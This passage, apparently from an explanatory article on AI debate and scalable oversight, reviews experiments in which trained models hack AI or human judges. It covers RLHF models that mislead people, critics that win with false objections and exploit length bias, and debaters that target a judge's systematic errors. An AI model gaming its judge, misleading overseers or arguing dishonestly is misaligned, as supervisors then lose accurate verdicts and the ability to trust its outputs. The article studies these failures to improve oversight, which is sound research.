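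The researchers also instructed AI judges to adopt the backgrounds and opinions of the human participants. GPT-4o with such a profile was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%. Letting debaters tailor their arguments to the judge's beliefs therefore didn't reduce accuracy, though neither debater had been trained to exploit those beliefs.

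Carro and colleagues got much worse results when they assigned beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4, which was right only about half the time after a debate. They suggest the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models knew. The content of the beliefs probably mattered too. A model told to doubt vaccines can still judge a claim about cloth masks on its merits, but a model told that supersonic airliners never existed must give up that belief to accept that the United States restricted them.

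## What changes when models are trained to win over the judge?

In most experiments so far, the advocates were not trained on judges' verdicts. Developers who adopted debate would use those verdicts as rewards over many thousands of contests, and each reward would make the model a little more likely to argue the same way again. A judge who does well in a single experiment could do much worse by the end of that training.

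Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer written in one particular style but rejects 90% of other wrong answers. If the model uses that style 1% of the time, the judge accepts about 11% of its wrong answers, and researchers would hardly notice the weakness. But training rewards the style whenever it appears. If each round doubles the odds that the model uses it, then after ten rounds the model uses it 91% of the time and the judge accepts 92% of its wrong answers, even though the judge is no worse and the model knows no more than before.

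Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to gain a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Training can go further than the method Khan and colleagues used, which could only select among arguments the model had already written.

### One model and a judge

Wen and colleagues (2024) found reward hacking with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming, although nobody told the models to mislead. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their predicted effect on the listener,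 their models also became more persuasive, but less accurate.

Those models are now old, but the same thing happens with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school-level maths problems, using a fixed AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps.

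| Judge | Correct answers, before → after | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

When Wang instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, its accuracy didn't collapse as it had under the weaker judges, but it didn't clearly improve either, so the model may have had little to learn from such short training. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points when trained on correct answers but didn't clearly improve when trained on any judge's approval.

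The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent. The strongest judge accepted one in which the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this kind of training rests on the false assumption that a model's verdict on an answer it has just been shown tracks whether the answer is correct.

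Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong before training were fooled less by the end. It is less clear whether this depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and model. This matters because AI models will keep improving while unaided human judges will not. In Wang's experiment, hacking did not consistently come sooner when the gap was wider, but nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

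### Adding a critic to the training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early attempt to train debaters, used science-fiction stories and assigned each debater an answer. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, but not when lone consultants had been trained to persuade them. However, the experiment had the same information asymmetry as the earlier story debates.

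Google DeepMind researchers tested training without hidden evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the people in RLHF.) They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker judge supervised a stronger model.

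In the version without debate, a generator writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. If the judge accepts the solution in six of the eight votes, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic receives the remaining 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. In a third version, the reward depends on the true answer, which shows roughly how much the generator could improve under perfect supervision.

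The researchers also used the true answers to measure reward hacking. At each stage of training, they counted right solutions that the judge accepted (*TP*) or rejected (*FN*), and wrong solutions that it accepted (*FP*) or rejected (*TN*). They combined the counts into a correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

correlation = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

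It equals 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Reward hacking shows up as a falling correlation, usually while approval rises. Here is an invented example with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Overall approval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
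| Late in training | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 96% | 0.20 |

The generator's reward has gone up by a third, although its solutions are no better. The truth advantage has fallen from 60 points to about 9.

This is broadly what happened to the generator that trained alone, except that its solutions got worse. Its reward kept rising, but the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

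Peak accuracies were close, at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate's lead of about 2 points closed 45% of the gap to training on true answers. That figure is rough because the researchers had only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one with true answers. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

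The difference in stability matters more. Developers would use an AI judge mainly for tasks without an answer key, where they can't tell when accuracy has peaked. If they trained the lone generator past that peak, it would become less accurate even as its reward rose.

Slower training may explain part of that stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the generator had less chance to drift toward the judge's weak points in the same number of steps. But when they matched earlier versions of each player against later ones, both players seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. This makes it less likely that debate merely delayed the hacking.

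The experiments also suggest why hacking spreads so easily. When the model was rewarded for true answers, it did much better on the problems it practised on than on new ones. That gap was much smaller when the reward was the judge's approval. The researchers' explanation is that an AI judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A model that learns to hack the judge on a few problems could therefore use the same habit on all the others.

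### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The lone generator hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth and raised accuracy, and letting the generator answer the critic improved both further. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the ordinary judge with a single critique. The rebuttal did not help in preliminary tests with the ordinary judge.

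This is some of the best evidence that replies themselves can matter. With the weakened judge, who was easily swayed, the critic relied mostly on false accusations about the solution, and a rebuttal gave the generator a chance to deny them. But the generator also became more aggressive when it replied, and the researchers say neither side behaved as they had hoped in these exchanges.

### When the critic exploits the judge

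A critic helps the judge but also gains from some of the judge's mistakes. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. It learned to get solutions rejected whether they were right or wrong, much as the lone generator had learned to get wrong solutions accepted.

Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, and the DeepMind researchers think debate training with current models needs some such restriction. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limits also address only one known bias, which developers found because they could compare verdicts with an answer key. They would find it harder to notice a subtler bias in a task without a key.

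The critic became less honest during training, despite instructions to be honest. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected them. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critics' agreement helped to reassure the judge, but those critics would probably stop agreeing if they were trained with the same reward.

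Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The generator could apparently win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had learned a deceptive aim in earlier training might not lose it as easily.

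In a separate test, the researchers kept the generator fixed and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for that. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right without being able to convince the judge, and debate depends on both abilities.

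Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar training experiment, also on mathematics and with a weaker AI judge, but the result was more worrying. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the contrast partly to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model had already nearly mastered, so they had to limit how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, which still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

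The two results are closer than they appear. DeepMind's critic dominated the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, so the limit may explain as much of the difference between the results as the harder problems do. The experiments also used different models, judges and problems, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

Solutions improved while the judge got worse, probably because training depends on which attempts earn more reward, not on whether each verdict is right. Suppose the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. The judge wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training continues to favor them.

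How much the critic's dishonesty matters therefore depends on what developers want from the debate. If they want a better problem solver, they can discard the critic after training. Irving and colleagues similarly imagined users skipping the debate and taking the answer. But if a person has to decide by reading the debate, a critic that has learned to discredit correct answers could do harm.

### Does the opponent have to train too?

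The 2018 proposal has both sides improve together, so that a debater who gets better at lying also faces a stronger opponent. Evidence conflicts on whether both sides need to improve. The DeepMind team tried fixed critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than having no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues tested debate on code, visual puzzles and formal proofs. They found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides, and that extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking where it occurred.

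The difference may arise because Gould and colleagues chose the best of many outputs instead of retraining the models. The outputs a proposer already produces may never include the arguments that defeat a fixed critic, and training for thousands of steps gives it more chances to find them.

Another option is to train the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 experiment in which players revealed parts of an image, compared the two formats as the players grew stronger. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy and stayed flat under debate. But debate barely did better than combining the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image, so the opponent seemed mainly to prevent hacking of the judge while revealing little new information. When the judge trained alongside the players, consultancy did about as well as debate.

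Retraining an image classifier is easy when the correct labels are available. Retraining is harder for a supervisor who doesn't know the answers, and people can't update their judgment after every batch of verdicts. None of these debate-training experiments used human judges. An AI judge that shares much of its design and training data with the debaters may have different weaknesses from a person, so the word limits that worked here might be unnecessary or not nearly enough for human judges.

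### Average performance and the worst case

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a more general argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which Carro and colleagues summarise. In a recursive debate, the two sides break a disputed claim into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can assess. If the judge's errors are systematic rather than random, a dishonest debater may be able to win.

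For example, suppose a judge believes that after five heads in a row, a fair coin is more likely to land tails. A debater defending a false forecast could build a ten-step argument in which nine steps are true and one rests on that belief. The honest opponent makes the best possible move by challenging the faulty step, but the judge agrees with the dishonest debater about that step and accepts the whole forecast.

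A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. If the judge is right about 99% of small claims and its errors are random, a debater who can build the argument around any one of 100 small claims has a 63% chance of having at least one that the judge gets wrong. With 300 claims, the chance is 95%. The debater still has to find such a claim, but training suits that search because it rewards every success.

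This is the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. An average-case test measures how often judges are right about typical debates, while a worst-case test measures whether they would still be right if a debater could steer the argument toward the claim they are most likely to misjudge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern only the average case, because they assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend. The same is true of nearly all the experiments with human judges described so far. Training experiments come closer to the worst case, but they reveal only the weaknesses that happen to turn up in a particular run.

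Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of varied judges could reduce the risk. If three judges each misjudge a claim 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share the same mistaken belief, they will be wrong about the same claims. A debater can aim for those claims, and adding more judges with the same belief would not help.

Carro and colleagues found signs of this problem when AI judges discussed a debate in groups of three. Among copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right general belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. In groups that mixed different models and personalities, the first rate fell to 19% and the second rose to 26%. This reversal was statistically significant in groups of seven but not in groups of three.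 The debaters had not been trained against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether a varied jury would withstand a debater that had learned the jury's shared weaknesses.

Another approach is to design the debate on the assumption that the judge makes mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. In one proposed protocol, one debater argues that a statement is true. The other argues that it is false and may tamper with some of the answers the protocol relies on. The idea is that a true statement should have enough support to survive the loss of a few answers, while an argument that relies on one of the judge's mistakes should fail. This would also make some true statements harder to defend, since an honest argument sometimes depends on a single fact.
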